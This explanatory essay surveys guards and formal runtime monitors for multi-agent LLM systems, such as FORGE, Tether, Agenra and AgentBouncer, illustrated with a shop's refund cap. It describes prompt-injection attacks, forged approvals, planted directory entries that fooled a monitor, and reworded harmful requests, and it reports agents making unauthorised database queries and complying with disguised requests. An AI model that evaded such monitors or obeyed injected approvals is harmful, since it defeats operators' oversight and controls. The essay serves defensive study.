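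When the router judges a conversation clean, it sends the conversation down what Mo and colleagues call the null route, which skips all five experts. The router is therefore the only check that every message goes through, although a developer might describe the design as five specialised guards on every message. The overall miss rate can't be lower than the share of unsafe conversations that the router sends down the null route. This is the same coverage problem as the refund cap's, one level up. The router's size therefore mattered. With the same experts and the smallest router, accuracy on familiar sources was 86.3%, slightly below the 87.4% of a single guard the size of that router.

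The null route doesn't seem to lose much on familiar material. The published scores and sample counts imply that RouteGuard with its largest router missed at most about 5% of unsafe conversations but wrongly flagged about a fifth of the safe ones. At that rate, the shop's 10,000 safe calls would produce about 2,000 false alarms, though the benchmark's safe conversations are probably harder to judge than a week of routine refunds.

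A shop could reduce the risk of the null route by not allowing it for certain types of action. For example, every call to the payment function would go to the expert for agents' actions, whatever the router's output, and the router could only add other experts. This applies the one-way rule from the health-checkup system to guards.

### When the guard shares the agent's errors

A second check adds little if it misses the same cases as the first, which can easily happen when two models have learned from similar data or read the same text. *Harnessing Disagreement* (2026) measured this overlap between two agents that sorted the same 82,332 cases, with error rates of 19.3% and 19.7%. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on 3.8% of cases, but both were wrong on 13.4%, about 3.5 times as many.

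When the first agent was wrong, the second was also wrong in 69% of cases (0.134 ÷ 0.193). A designer who multiplied the two error rates would expect the second agent to catch four in five of the first one's mistakes, but it caught fewer than one in three. Escalating only the cases on which the two disagreed would also have missed most of the dangerously low ratings. After a rule that favoured the more cautious answer was applied, 90.6% of the cases with such ratings were ones on which the agents agreed.

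The overlap can be worse when a model checks its own work. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, asked models to rate computer code and other actions, either in a new conversation or in the one where the model had produced them. In a new conversation, the ratings separated correct from incorrect code almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. This fell to 0.92 when the model rated its own code in a later turn, and to 0.89 when it wrote and rated the code in the same reply. The models mostly erred by rating bad code too highly. In one test, they were five times as likely to approve a code change that had followed a planted instruction.

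The bias appeared when the code was in the conversation as the model's own earlier reply, but telling a model that it had written the code made little difference. Longer reasoning didn't reliably reduce the bias. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found a related weakness. Most models often fail to correct errors in their own output that they would correct if someone else presented them.

An orchestrator that plans a refund and then answers "Is this safe?" in the same conversation is therefore a poor guard, even if the same model would do well elsewhere. Asking the question in a new conversation largely avoids this bias and adds little overhead. Developers can easily miss the problem because they usually test guards on fixed examples. On code that another model had written, the follow-up format also scored 0.99.

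Running the guard in a new conversation doesn't help if the model misreads the evidence itself. To catch that error, the guard needs a different model, different information or both. Auto mode's classifier has different information, since it never reads a web page that misled the agent. But it may not have a different model, because Claude Code may fall back on the session's model when the classifier's default is unavailable.

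Even a person and a model make some of the same mistakes. In Anthropic's study, auto mode let through 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The human testers would have blocked about 16 of those 116 if their errors had been unrelated to the classifier's, but they blocked only 6. Requiring both to approve would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. A program that compares $570 with $500 is a more independent second check than a person or a model, because a persuasive email can't change the comparison. But it can't help with the questions of meaning for which the shop wanted a guard.

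## Rule-based and formally verified monitors at the tool call

A program that compares $570 with $500 before a payment is a small runtime monitor. Its state is what it has to remember about earlier events. When an agent proposes a tool call, the surrounding software holds the call and passes it to the monitor as an event. The monitor uses the event and the state to return a verdict of "allow" or "block". If the call is allowed, the monitor updates the state and the software runs the call. A blocked call doesn't run or change the state. For the refund cap, the state is the customer's refund total R and the event is a refund of amount a. The monitor allows the refund, and replaces R with R + a, only if R + a ≤ 500.

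No model takes part in this verdict, so the difficulty moves to writing the right rule and supplying the monitor with accurate events.

### Which rules a monitor can enforce

In 2000, the computer scientist Fred Schneider worked out which policies a monitor can enforce if it observes a single run and can only stop it. The answer is safety properties, and the same limit applies to agents, as Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues note in *Tether* (2026). A policy is a safety property if every run that breaks it does so at a definite moment, after which nothing can repair the breach. Let P be the set of runs that comply with the policy. Then P is a safety property if

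for every run σ outside P, some finite beginning τ of σ has no continuation in P.

The refund cap is a safety property, because the unapproved payment that takes a total from $420 to $570 breaks it permanently. "Every customer eventually gets a reply" is not a safety property, because the reply could still come however long the customer has waited. "Every customer gets a reply within 24 hours" is a safety property, but a monitor that can only block calls can't enforce it, because it can't stop the deadline from passing or write the reply.

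Confidentiality is harder to enforce because checking it means comparing several possible runs, and a monitor observes only one. Suppose outsiders must learn nothing about customers' data from the shop's emails. An email that says "your parcel is delayed" reveals something only if a different record would have led to a different email, which the monitor can't determine from the current run. Designers therefore give it a stricter rule that it can check, such as "no outside email after reading a customer's file".

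### A two-state monitor for outside email

An automaton with two states, Clear and Restricted, can enforce this rule. It starts in Clear.

| State | An agent reads a customer's file | An agent sends an outside email | Any other call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | allow, switch to Restricted | allow | allow |
| Restricted | allow | block | allow |

In the shop, this monitor would block the confirmation for the headphones, because the customer is an outsider and the account agent has read the customer's file. The shop could define the monitor's state as the set F of customers whose files the system has read, and allow an email to customer r only if F contains nobody but r. The confirmation would then go out, but once the system had read two customers' files in a run, it could no longer email either of them in that run.

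The shop also has to decide whether each agent gets its own automaton or all the agents share one. If each has its own, the account agent can read a file and pass the contents to the mail agent, whose automaton is still in Clear. If they share one, a read by any agent blocks all the others from sending email, including agents that never received anything from the file.

Three systems from 2026 apply the rule more precisely by tracking where data went as well as the order of events. If an agent reads a customer's file and then tries to email a supplier the shop's public price list, the automaton blocks the email even though it contains nothing confidential.

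### FORGE: rules over a graph of influences

Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, present FORGE, which records a run as a graph. Its nodes are messages, tool calls and tool results, and an arrow from one node to another means that the earlier event may have influenced the later one. Developers write policies in Datalog, a logic language that originated in database research. In Datalog, the email rule takes three lines, where ":-" means "if" and a comma means "and":

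```
Deny(a)     :- OutsideEmail(a), FromFile(a).
FromFile(e) :- CustomerFile(e).
FromFile(e) :- DependsOn(e, d), FromFile(d).
```

The last line applies to its own results, so it follows chains of influence of any length. If the account agent tells a summarising agent about a file and the summarising agent briefs the mail agent, the mail agent's email counts as coming from the file. An agent in the same system that received nothing from the file can still send email.

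The graph is less precise within a single agent. FORGE assumes that each reply from a model depends on every message in its history, so once an agent has read a file, everything it writes afterwards counts as coming from the file. The rule above therefore blocks the price list too. If the account agent reports to an orchestrator that is itself a model, all the orchestrator's later instructions also count as coming from the file, and the graph restricts the specialists much as the shared automaton did. Palumbo and colleagues' example is narrower, because it blocks an outside email only if untrusted text also influenced it.

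FORGE guarantees that an action the policy denies never runs, provided that every relevant action passes through the monitor before it takes effect and that the recorded facts are accurate. Because the policy is written in Datalog, every query finishes and has exactly one answer. The trusted parts are the code that intercepts calls, the code that records the graph, the monitor and the policy. Developers can have a language model translate a written policy into Datalog, but nothing guarantees that the translation is correct, so they must check that every requirement has a rule and that every rule is based on the text.

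How many ordinary tasks an agent can still complete depends heavily on the policy. Palumbo and colleagues tested two policies on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, repeating the user's request after each batch of tool results in both cases. The stricter policy blocked every consequential call once untrusted text had entered the agent's context. It cut the attack success rate to 0.6%, but the agent completed only 33.2% of ordinary tasks. The other policy checked each action's arguments to determine whether the user had requested the effect and whether the recipient came from an acceptable source. With this policy, 0.9% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 62.5% of ordinary tasks.

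Palumbo and colleagues also tested FORGE on a multi-agent system that looks for links between drugs and health outcomes. Agents needed a supervisor's approval before querying a database of drug labels, but without FORGE they made 40 unauthorised queries in 15 runs. With FORGE they made none and still got all 15 answers right. The average run time rose from 59.4 to 67.3 seconds. An approval was valid only for the session in which the agent obtained it, so each new delegation needed its own approval.

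### Tether: labels that travel with files

Tether, from Google DeepMind, checks shell commands that agents run. A command's effects are hard to predict from its text, so Tether runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system and records its system calls, which are the program's requests to the operating system. A proxy holds any outgoing network request. Tether infers a sequence of abstract actions, such as "read", "copy" or "upload", from these traces and checks them against the policy. If the policy allows them all, Tether makes the file changes permanent and forwards the request. Otherwise it discards both.

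Every file has a label such as Public or Sensitive, and so does the agent's context. Reading a file raises the context's label to at least the file's. Copying a file gives the copy the original's label but leaves the context's label unchanged. The email rule then becomes

allow an upload of file f only if max(label of context, label of f) ≤ Public.

This blocks the price list if the agent has read the customer's file, but allows it if the agent has only moved that file between folders. The labels also prevent a leak that a list of forbidden commands would miss. In Sistla and colleagues' example, an agent uploads a harmless report, copies a confidential inventory over the report, and repeats the upload. Tether allows the first upload and blocks the second, even though the two commands are identical.

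Sistla and colleagues wrote the policy language in Lean 4, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. They proved general facts about the policy language, for instance that adding a permissive rule never overrides an existing denial. They also proved seven properties of the policy used in their experiments, for runs of any length. One is that data labelled Secret never enters an agent's context if the agent starts without secret data.

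These proofs concern abstract actions and don't cover the translation of system calls into those actions, the operating system, the tracing software or the proxy. Sistla and colleagues tested the translation with randomly generated file operations and with an agent instructed to get past the monitor. In early versions, the agent succeeded in up to 40% of attempts, partly because the tracing missed hard links, which give one file several names. After repairs over three versions, it succeeded in none. Such mistakes don't contradict the proofs, because the policy was applied correctly to the wrong abstract action.

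### Agenra: permissions that run out

In *Agenra*, Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026) describe a system that labels individual values. Agenra stores each tool result as a value that can't be changed, and later calls refer to it by a handle. When an agent sends an email, Agenra looks up the values behind the handles and combines their labels. The shop could label customer files Confidential and allow only Public data to leave by email. The agent could then email the price list even after reading a customer file, because the value in the email is public. The agent could still convey something about the file by choosing which of two public documents to send, and Shivakumar and colleagues don't claim to prevent every leak of that kind.

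A label doesn't specify who may receive the data or how often, so Agenra adds permissions with quotas, such as one email to an address that must come from a designated directory lookup. The user's and the application's permission lists must both allow the call. Agenra deducts the use before the tool runs and doesn't restore it if the tool fails, so an agent can't send a second email by reporting that the first attempt timed out.

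The refund cap doesn't fit this scheme well because the quotas count uses within one task, while the cap limits total dollars over a month. Agenra could limit a task to five refunds of at most $100 each, but that would block the $120 refund for the headphones.

Agenra checks live calls with the same compiled Lean code that its proofs describe. Shivakumar and colleagues prove that no permission exceeds its quota, that a permitted address came from the designated lookup, and that an approval for one exact call works only once. The proofs assume that calls arrive one at a time. They do not cover the Python code that translates the policy and passes calls to Lean, the behaviour of the tools, or the labels that developers assign to data sources.

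### Protection, lost work and delay

| System | Test | Protection | Legitimate work | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FORGE, argument policy | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | Attack success fell from 14.1% to 0.9% | Tasks completed fell from 83.7% to 62.5% | Average run rose from 5.9 to 7.7 seconds |
| Tether | Recorded runs of coding agents | Blocked all 344 harmful runs in scope | Blocked 4.7% of 1,590 harmless runs | Significant, from system-call tracing |
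| Agenra | Sending a report, Qwen model | Forbidden sends fell from 15 of 20 to 0 of 20 | 5 of 20 completed under attack, with or without Agenra | 1 to 3 milliseconds per workflow, plus 22 to set up |

The tests differ too much to rank the systems. In another FORGE test, the median decision took under a millisecond, so most of FORGE's delay comes from elsewhere, including the extra steps an agent takes after a refusal. The median AgentDojo run was only about 6% slower, which suggests that a minority of runs account for much of the rise in the average.

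Tether's perfect score covers only runs in which every action ran in the foreground and produced a trace that Tether can model. Sistla and colleagues also refined the policy on benchmark traces until it no longer blocked too much harmless work, so the 4.7% is probably lower than a new user would get with a first draft. On the same runs, a version of Claude Code's auto mode blocked 91.6% of the harmful runs and 9.7% of the harmless ones. When the researchers gave it Tether's policy as text, it blocked fewer harmless runs (3.5%) but also fewer harmful ones (89.2%). It couldn't detect attacks hidden inside scripts, because the command line didn't show what the scripts would do.

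Agenra's test was small, and the researchers' hand-written guard stopped the same forbidden sends. In further trials with Claude models, no attack succeeded even without a guard, so those trials provide no evidence of protection.

### Temporal logic on recorded attacks

In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) tested general-purpose rules on attacks that other researchers had recorded. They wrote the rules in a temporal logic, which can express conditions such as "at some earlier point" and "within the last 24 hours", and evaluated them with existing monitoring software. Because no agent ran during the study, it measured how often a rule would have fired but not what an agent would have done after being blocked.

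Five rules each required approval before a risky action, such as a payment, a deletion or an outside message. They fired on 70.1% of the successful attacks on GPT-4o in AgentDojo and on 29.3% of the 123 harmless runs. On STAC, a set of 483 attacks built from steps that each look innocent, they caught the final harmful step in 71.8% of cases.

Kekatos and colleagues don't report precision, the share of alarms that are real, and AgentDojo's own mixture would give a misleading figure because it has more than fifty attacked runs for each harmless one. If 1% of a system's runs contained a successful attack and the rest were harmless, precision would be

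0.01 × 0.701 / (0.01 × 0.701 + 0.99 × 0.293) = 0.024

so about one alarm in 42 would be real. The researchers consider the rules suitable for choosing runs for human review but not for blocking calls.

The main cause is missing data. An AgentDojo user sends one message at the start and can't approve anything later, so the rule "no payment without an earlier approval" flags every payment, just as a list of forbidden words would. On τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark in which the agent must ask for confirmation, 52.5% of recorded runs contain an approval before a change. But τ-bench has no labelled attacks, so it can't measure how many the rules would catch.

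A rule that uses the recorded history does better. For the banking tasks, Kekatos and colleagues wrote one that allows a transfer only to a known payee:

for every payee p, transfer(p) requires that known(p) was true at some earlier point.

The rule treated a payee as known if the account number had appeared in a field labelled "recipient" or "sender". Compared with the rule that fired on every transfer, it cut alarms on harmless banking runs from 44% to 24%, but detection of successful attacks also fell, from 79.2% to 70.0%. There were only 25 harmless runs, but results pooled across many models also showed a clear reduction in these alarms.

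The researchers then attacked the rule by adding a line naming the attacker's account, in the format of a directory entry, to each flagged run. This made the monitor accept the payee in 94% of the 403 flagged banking runs. The same attack worked on 99% of 203 flagged runs in which a similar rule checked email recipients. It didn't need to deceive the agent's model because it targeted the monitor's record. A shop's monitor that approves refunds to any card number listed after "card on file" would have the same weakness if it also read customers' emails.

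The repaired rule accepts a payee only from the answer to a lookup that the agent actually made. None of the planted lines worked against it. On runs without planted lines, it caught the same number of attacks and raised the same number of false alarms as the weak rule, so testing without planted lines couldn't have told the two apart. The repaired rule would still fail if an attacker could forge a lookup or control the database that answers it.

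### Withdrawing tools after an untrusted read

A monitor can avoid judging where each value came from by removing dangerous tools as soon as untrusted text arrives. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, defines a capability monitor whose state C is the set of tools an agent may use:

- It allows a call to tool t only if t is in C.
- A trusted input, such as a message from the user, may add tools to C.
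- A read of untrusted text removes a fixed set of tools from C. Dongol calls this removal a fence.

In Dongol's example, Alice asks an agent to summarise an email. The agent has already looked up her account number and can fetch web pages. The email tells the agent to fetch a URL on the attacker's site that contains the account number. With the fence, the agent loses permission to use the fetch tool once it reads the email. It may still try to obey the email, but the monitor denies the call. The summary doesn't need the fetch tool, so blocking it doesn't affect Alice's request.

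Many useful agents disclose data on purpose. For example, Alice may want hers to send her availability to anyone who requests a meeting. Dongol therefore defines security relative to a reference agent that follows the same plan under the same monitor but never obeys untrusted text. The agent is relatively secure if, whenever an attacker can distinguish two possible values of Alice's private data through it, the attacker could also distinguish them, with some input, through the reference agent. This definition permits the meeting replies but not an injection that adds a password reset code to them.

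Dongol proves that the fence makes every plan relatively secure if it permanently removes every tool an injection could call at the first untrusted read. The theorem covers any wording of the attack. It assumes that each injection causes a single call and that when the model follows an injection doesn't depend on secrets or on the monitor's replies. It also assumes that the attacker sees the contents and order of messages but not their timing. The Isabelle/HOL proof assistant checked the proofs, and the whole development is about 31,600 lines long.

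The formal analysis also shows that if the plan itself requests the removal, it must do so before the first untrusted read, because an injection can act between the read and the removal. The scope of an approval matters too. If Alice approves "the next email", an injected call can use the approval to send her private data, and the monitor then blocks her own reply. If she approves the exact text, the injected call can send only that text, but an attacker who can time the message may still learn whether the private data equals the approved reply.

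Dongol points out a gap in relative security. Suppose the planned task lets an outsider guess a code and replies "right" or "wrong". The outsider can already distinguish any two codes by guessing one of them, so an injection that sends the whole code counts as relatively secure. The definition also doesn't require the agent to be useful. A monitor that denies every call passes, because the reference agent runs under the same monitor and can't make any calls either.

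The theorem doesn't cover the shop. It excludes multi-agent systems and agents whose model chooses each call as it goes, since those have no fixed plan to compare with. It also covers only data leaks, not unauthorised actions such as a refund that reveals no data. The monitor could still remove the payment function after an untrusted read, but every refund begins with a customer's message, which is untrusted. Removing the function permanently would therefore block legitimate refunds as well as fraudulent ones.

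### Control below the agent framework

All these monitors except Tether work mainly with the calls and messages that an agent framework exposes, though FORGE also intercepts requests made through common web libraries. A tool can do more than its call declares. *AgentBouncer* gives the example of a tool that validates a software patch, as it claims to, but also deletes a file of password data. The call and its result both look normal, so a guard that reads only them would not detect the deletion. A monitor that kills the process after detecting the deletion acts too late to prevent it.

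AgentBouncer holds each relevant system call before the operating system carries it out, and a proxy does the same for network requests. In the example, AgentBouncer denies only the deletion. The tool receives a "permission denied" error, the agent receives a note explaining the refusal, and the work continues. AgentBouncer's language model judges requests that the prepared profile doesn't settle, and it needs more confidence that an action is safe when the action seems less necessary.

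The researchers combined 340 attacks with ordinary programming tasks. The attacks used planted instructions, malicious tools, infected scripts and poisoned code repositories. Attacks succeeded in 99.4% of runs without a defence and in 10.6% with AgentBouncer. In runs without attacks, agents completed 72.9% of tasks with AgentBouncer and 71.5% without it, and 0.25% of harmless tool calls failed. AgentBouncer added an average of 47 seconds and about a third of a cent per task. The delay is tolerable for a coding job that takes many minutes but long for a customer waiting in a chat.

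AgentBouncer isn't a formal monitor, as the 36 successful attacks illustrate. It intercepts tool calls the same way every time, but a model produces many of its verdicts. That model also reads the working agent's explanation of the tool call, which a planted instruction may have shaped. Claude Code's auto mode withholds such explanations from its classifier for that reason.

AgentBouncer needs the explanation because a system call can show that a program opened a file or contacted an address, but not whose refund was involved or whether a manager approved it. Tether has the same limitation. In 17 of its 74 false alarms, the agent had read files marked as sensitive, often by searching a whole folder for a word. Such a search opens every file, and the trace doesn't show whether the agent used anything from the sensitive ones, so Tether assumed that it had. Most network traffic is also encrypted,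 and Tether currently decrypts secure web requests only when they go to the simulated services in its tests. Without decrypting a payment request, a monitor can't distinguish a $120 refund from a $1,200 one.

For the shop, control at this level therefore helps less with enforcing the cap than with blocking other routes to the payment provider, such as a script that contacts it directly.

### What a correct monitor can still get wrong

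A monitor can't enforce a requirement that nobody wrote down. Agenra's policy for sending a report originally required only that the email's text be public. An agent could comply by sending unrelated public text, as five calls recorded in the trials would have done. The researchers added a rule that the text must come from the tool that removes private fields. An agent could still run that tool on an attacker's text instead of the report, so they added a second rule to prevent this, although the proofs about the monitor had been valid even before either rule was added.

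Changing a rule can also have effects that its author didn't expect. Shivakumar and colleagues describe a task that may delete records A and B once each. The monitor tries two permissions in order, one for deleting B and one for deleting A. Someone then widens the first permission to cover either record. An agent that deletes A first now uses up the wider permission, so it can no longer delete B but can delete A again. Agenra checks whether a revised policy still allows every sequence of calls that the old one allowed. On 51 revisions written for the purpose, it certified all 21 that did and none of the 30 that didn't. A revision that passes this check can still be unsafe. For example, raising a limit from one email to two keeps every old sequence but also permits a second email.

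Shell commands remain hard to monitor even for Tether, which observes their effects. It can't follow a background process after the command that started it has finished, and it doesn't model what happens inside a database. It can detect both and either block them or ask the user. But developers use databases and background processes all the time, so blocking them would prevent a lot of ordinary work.

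Some harms leave no sign in the sequence of actions. For example, an agent that gives a patient bad advice makes the same tool calls as one that gives good advice. Kekatos and colleagues ran their general rules on R-Judge, a set of agent records that includes unsafe advice, misinformation and breaches of privacy. The rules fired on 23.6% of the unsafe records and 16.3% of the safe ones, so they barely distinguished the two. Sistla and colleagues concluded that no formal monitor could judge 28.2% of the runs in one of their benchmarks and 22.1% in the other, because judging them requires understanding the content, such as whether an edit to a permitted file is malicious. FORGE lets a rule call a classifier in such cases, but the verdict is then only as reliable as the classifier.

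A monitor can apply the right rule to false data from a source it trusts. Agenra can prove that an address came from the designated directory, but if someone has altered the address there, the email passes every check and goes to the wrong person. The refund cap similarly depends on the shop's records. If a clerk enters a refund under the wrong customer's number, it doesn't count towards the right customer's total.

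## Experiments that compare the agents' judgment with a check at the tool

Suppose a shop caps payments to customers at $500 and tests the check that enforces the cap 1,000 times, and no customer gets more than $500. If the agents never tried to exceed the cap, the test provides no evidence about the check. If they tried 400 times, the check stopped 400 overpayments, but its code refuses every payment over the cap, so it would have stopped them in any test.

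Researchers can distinguish the agents' judgment from the effect of the check by counting requested and committed actions separately. An agent requests an action by writing the tool call, and the tool commits the action by carrying it out. The rate of forbidden requests measures the agents' judgment, while the rate of forbidden commits measures the whole system. A zero rate of forbidden commits holds by construction if it follows from how the researchers set up the experiment. Such a result can confirm that the software has no obvious bug or bypass, but it isn't evidence that the check's rules are right.

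### A validator that approves everything

In *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026) built a system in which a supervisor passes each task to three components in a fixed order. A Researcher retrieves documents, a Validator decides whether to approve the action, and an Executor carries it out on a database of email records. The supervisor is ordinary code, so no text can hijack it. The team ran 60 tasks, 24 of them unsafe, three times each.

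In one version, the Executor acts on any approval. In the other, it requires a signed token that is valid for one task and one use, and it checks a separate policy to see whether the action is allowed on that data.

The researchers attacked the system in two ways. In one attack, they replaced the Validator with a routine that approves everything and holds the key for signing tokens. In the other, they left the Validator alone but planted a forged approval in a document that the Researcher retrieved. They measured the damage to the Validator with the Judgment Bypass Rate:

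JBR = (attacked unsafe tasks in which the Validator's real review was bypassed) / (all attacked unsafe tasks)

With a forged document, a review counts as bypassed if the Validator approves an unsafe task.

| Attack | Executor's own checks | JBR | Unsafe tasks carried out | Safe tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced Validator | off | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Replaced Validator | on | 100% | 0% | 0% |
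| Forged approval in a document | off | 0% | 0% | 59.3% |
| Forged approval in a document | on | 0% | 0% | 49.1% |

When the Validator was replaced with a routine that approves everything, the Executor's checks cut unsafe actions from 100% to 0%. Both figures follow from the test's design. Such a routine lets every unsafe task through if nothing else checks them, and the policy the Executor enforced was a copy of the labels that the researchers used to decide which tasks were unsafe. The researchers repeated the test with a policy they had written without using the labels. It also stopped every unsafe action, but the same group wrote it, and it agreed with the labels on all 60 tasks.

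The supervisor routed every task correctly, and every task reached the point where the Validator should have reviewed it. Correct routing didn't help, because the supervisor couldn't tell a real approval from a forged one.

The researchers also tested the Executor's two checks separately against the replaced Validator. The policy check stopped everything on its own, while the token check stopped nothing. They used only one random seed, but more runs probably wouldn't change the result, since an attacker with the signing key can produce a valid token for any action. For example, if the shop's payment function checked only for the router's signature, a thief with the router's key could issue refunds of any amount. Tokens should still prevent forgery and reuse by attackers who lack the key, but Safin and colleagues didn't test that.

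The zeros for the forged document are due to the Validator, which never approved an unsafe task and so left the Executor's checks nothing to stop. But the forged approvals also led the Validator to block about half of the safe tasks. The difference between 59.3% and 49.1% must be due to chance, because the Executor's checks can only increase the number of blocked tasks.

To reduce this overblocking, the researchers added an Observer, an extra model call between the Researcher and the Validator. It removes claims that someone has already approved the task, but it doesn't judge whether the task is safe and can't approve or block anything. With the Observer, the share of safe tasks blocked fell from 49.1% to 7.4%. The JBR rose from 0% to 4.2%, or about 3 of 72 unsafe tasks, probably because the Validator no longer rejected tasks out of general suspicion. The Executor's policy stopped all of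 these unsafe tasks. They are the study's only evidence of a tool check correcting mistakes that a working model actually made.

The forged approvals were also very easy to spot. In a separate test on 60 clean and 60 attacked documents, the Observer classified every one correctly. Subtler wording would probably be harder to detect. All the agents ran on one mid-sized model, Gemma 4 31B.

### How many signers an attacker needs

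Requiring several signatures is a natural response to the risk of a stolen key. *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?*, by Zhu and colleagues, offers a way to measure how much this helps. Its example is a $100 expense claim that nobody has approved. The paper describes the system with three separate structures:

- **Communication:** which agents can send messages to which others.
- **Authorisation:** which groups of signers can approve each action.
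- **Execution:** which agents can ask the tool to act, and whether the tool checks the approval first.

An agent that passes on the message "the expense is approved" may not be allowed to sign the approval, and an agent that can sign it may not have access to the payment tool. Diagrams of multi-agent systems often use the same arrows for passing messages, signing approvals and accessing tools, so it is easy to assume that an agent with one of these powers has the others.

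The authority cut is the smallest number of signers an attacker must compromise to produce a valid approval of a false claim. If 𝒬(x) is the collection of groups that can approve action x, then

κ(x) = the size of the smallest group in 𝒬(x)

If one signature is enough, κ is 1. Under a two-of-three rule with signers A, B and C, the groups are {A, B}, {A, C} and {B, C}, so κ is 2, and an attacker who controls only A can't produce a valid approval. This assumes that every signer has its own key and that honest signers don't approve false claims. If the shop's three signers were agents with their keys in the same file, an attacker could forge an approval after one break-in. The rule would also fail if all three agents believed the same misleading email, even if nobody stole a key.

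In an experiment with 48 tasks, Zhu and colleagues gave each of four models 240 cases in which the claim was false and the approval invalid. The tool verified every approval with fixed code.

| Model | Requested the protected action | Tool committed it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 52.1% | 0.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 54.2% | 0.0% |

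The check at the tool guarantees the zeros in the last column, while the request rates are experimental findings. Without the check, a company that replaced GPT-5.4 with Llama to save money would have gone from almost no false payments to making one in more than half of these cases. With the check, changing models would not have affected safety in these cases.

After each of 257 refusals, the researchers told the model the true state of the claim, and the model always chose a safe next step, such as asking for confirmation. This is encouraging, but a real system may not tell an agent the true state when it refuses the agent's request.

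In a test on 80 tasks, the tool committed no false actions when the attacker controlled fewer signers than the authority cut. When the attacker reached the cut, false claims with valid signatures passed the tool's check, and it committed every false action. The rule determines whether a valid approval can exist, but the model still had to request the action each time. This result comes from Llama alone, because Claude and Nemotron failed preliminary behavioral tests. Requiring more signatures can also make agents too cautious. In an earlier experiment with a two-of-three rule, Claude acted in only 0.8% of the cases where action was justified.

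The researchers also tested whether a message's route through the system affects how often models take the protected action. When they changed the route but kept the final text the same, none of 27 comparisons showed a clear difference of ten percentage points or more. Larger differences appeared when agents along the route could rewrite the message, but these depended on the model. In one setting, switching routes reduced false payments by 33 percentage points with GPT-5.4 and slightly increased them with Llama. The route itself therefore seems to matter less than how agents change the text along the way.

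### A total of zero that hides opposite effects

Rewriting can make a harmful request look like routine work. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Operational Reframing and Approval-Framed Delegation in Multi-Agent LLM Safety*, studied this in a system where a planner writes steps and an executor follows them. They wrote two versions of each of 30 harmful requests. For example, a request to print a secret payment key became a request to validate that the key was installed. They then changed one part of the process at a time and measured how often the executor complied.

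| What the executor receives | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| The plain harmful request | 43.3% | 8.9% |
| The reworded request | 64.4% | 23.3% |
| The planner's response to the reworded request | 41.1% | 27.8% |
| The planner's response, plus a statement that the planner has approved the task | 43.3% | 38.9% |

Subtracting each row from the next gives the effect of each change. For GPT-4o-mini, the total is

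21.1 (rewording) − 23.3 (planner) + 2.2 (approval statement) = 0

Rewording made the executor much more compliant, but the planner happened to cancel that out, so an evaluator who compared only the plain request with the complete system would wrongly conclude that the system made no difference. For Gemini, all three changes increased compliance, by 14.4, 4.5 and 11.1 points. Of the four models tested, Gemini was the safest on plain requests, but its compliance rose the most in the complete system.

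The planner, Claude Haiku 4.5, protected the executor, GPT-4o-mini, mainly by refusing requests. In a follow-up with plain requests, the executor complied with 6.3% of the tasks the planner had refused (consistent with 1 of 16) and 78.6% of those the planner had written steps for (consistent with 11 of 14). Liu and colleagues note that 78.6% is higher than the 64.4% for reworded requests without a planner, and suggest that a planner's steps can make a request more dangerous. However, the comparison is uneven because the planner had already removed the requests it judged most objectionable and the executor had been told that the rest were approved. The sample of 14 tasks is also small.

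In a separate test, the researchers replaced the approval statement with an instruction to evaluate the task independently. Compliance with harmful requests fell from 60.0% to 13.3% for GPT-4o-mini and from 60.0% to 23.3% for DeepSeek's model. Developers should probably make this change, since it is quick. But the instruction is only a guideline, and an executor that still complies with 13% of harmful requests can't enforce an invariant.

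The exact figures are uncertain. The model that judged compliance reported 13 to 28 points more of it than two other models did on the same outputs. None of the individual effects in the main experiment remained statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests. When the researchers added 84 tasks adapted from other benchmarks, rewording clearly increased compliance for three of the models, by 16 to 24 points, and had almost no effect on Claude Haiku 4.5. The researchers wrote the reworded requests themselves, so the study doesn't measure how often a planner would disguise a harmful request on its own.

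The executors also had no tools, so the study measured only what they wrote. A check on the finished tool call would not have to interpret the request, because a $600 refund exceeds the shop's cap even if the request is worded as a "ledger correction".

### Gates that helped agents finish their work

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, found a case where a check that blocks actions raised the number of tasks that agents completed. They used the airline part of τ²-bench, in which an agent must follow a written policy on bookings. The tool for cancelling a reservation doesn't check whether the policy allows the cancellation. In 78% of GPT-4o-mini's failed runs, the database ended up wrong but no tool had reported an error.

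The researchers added four gates, short pieces of code that check a proposed call against the database before it runs. One blocks a cancellation unless the fare, booking time, insurance and flight status make it eligible. A blocked agent receives the reason and can try something else. The gates raised the share of successful runs from 29.6% to 42.0%, and repeating the experiment with three times as many runs gave almost the same gain. The share of tasks on which the agent succeeded in all five attempts rose from 8% to 26%.

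This improvement had to be measured, because a gate guarantees only that a call its rule forbids doesn't run, and the agent still has to complete the task. The gates helped because a forbidden cancellation is hard to undo, so blocking it leaves the agent a chance to succeed. On the 26 tasks where a gate blocked something, success rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. On the other 24, the change was small enough to be due to chance. In one task, a customer gives the agent false information to get a cancellation, but this doesn't affect the gate because it reads the booking record. Agents succeeded in all 16 attempts with the gates and in at most one of 16 without them.

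The cancellation gate blocked 161 calls, all correctly. A gate on baggage changes blocked 42, but only 2 of those calls were wrong. Both gates are deterministic, so a gate's consistency is not evidence that its rule is correct.

Reddy and colleagues attribute nearly all of the improvement to the cancellation gate, but their other results support this less strongly than they suggest. Removing that gate from a set of five lowered the success rate by only 2 points. Removing a gate on passenger numbers, which had also made no mistakes, raised it by 4 points. Both changes are small enough that they may be mostly noise.

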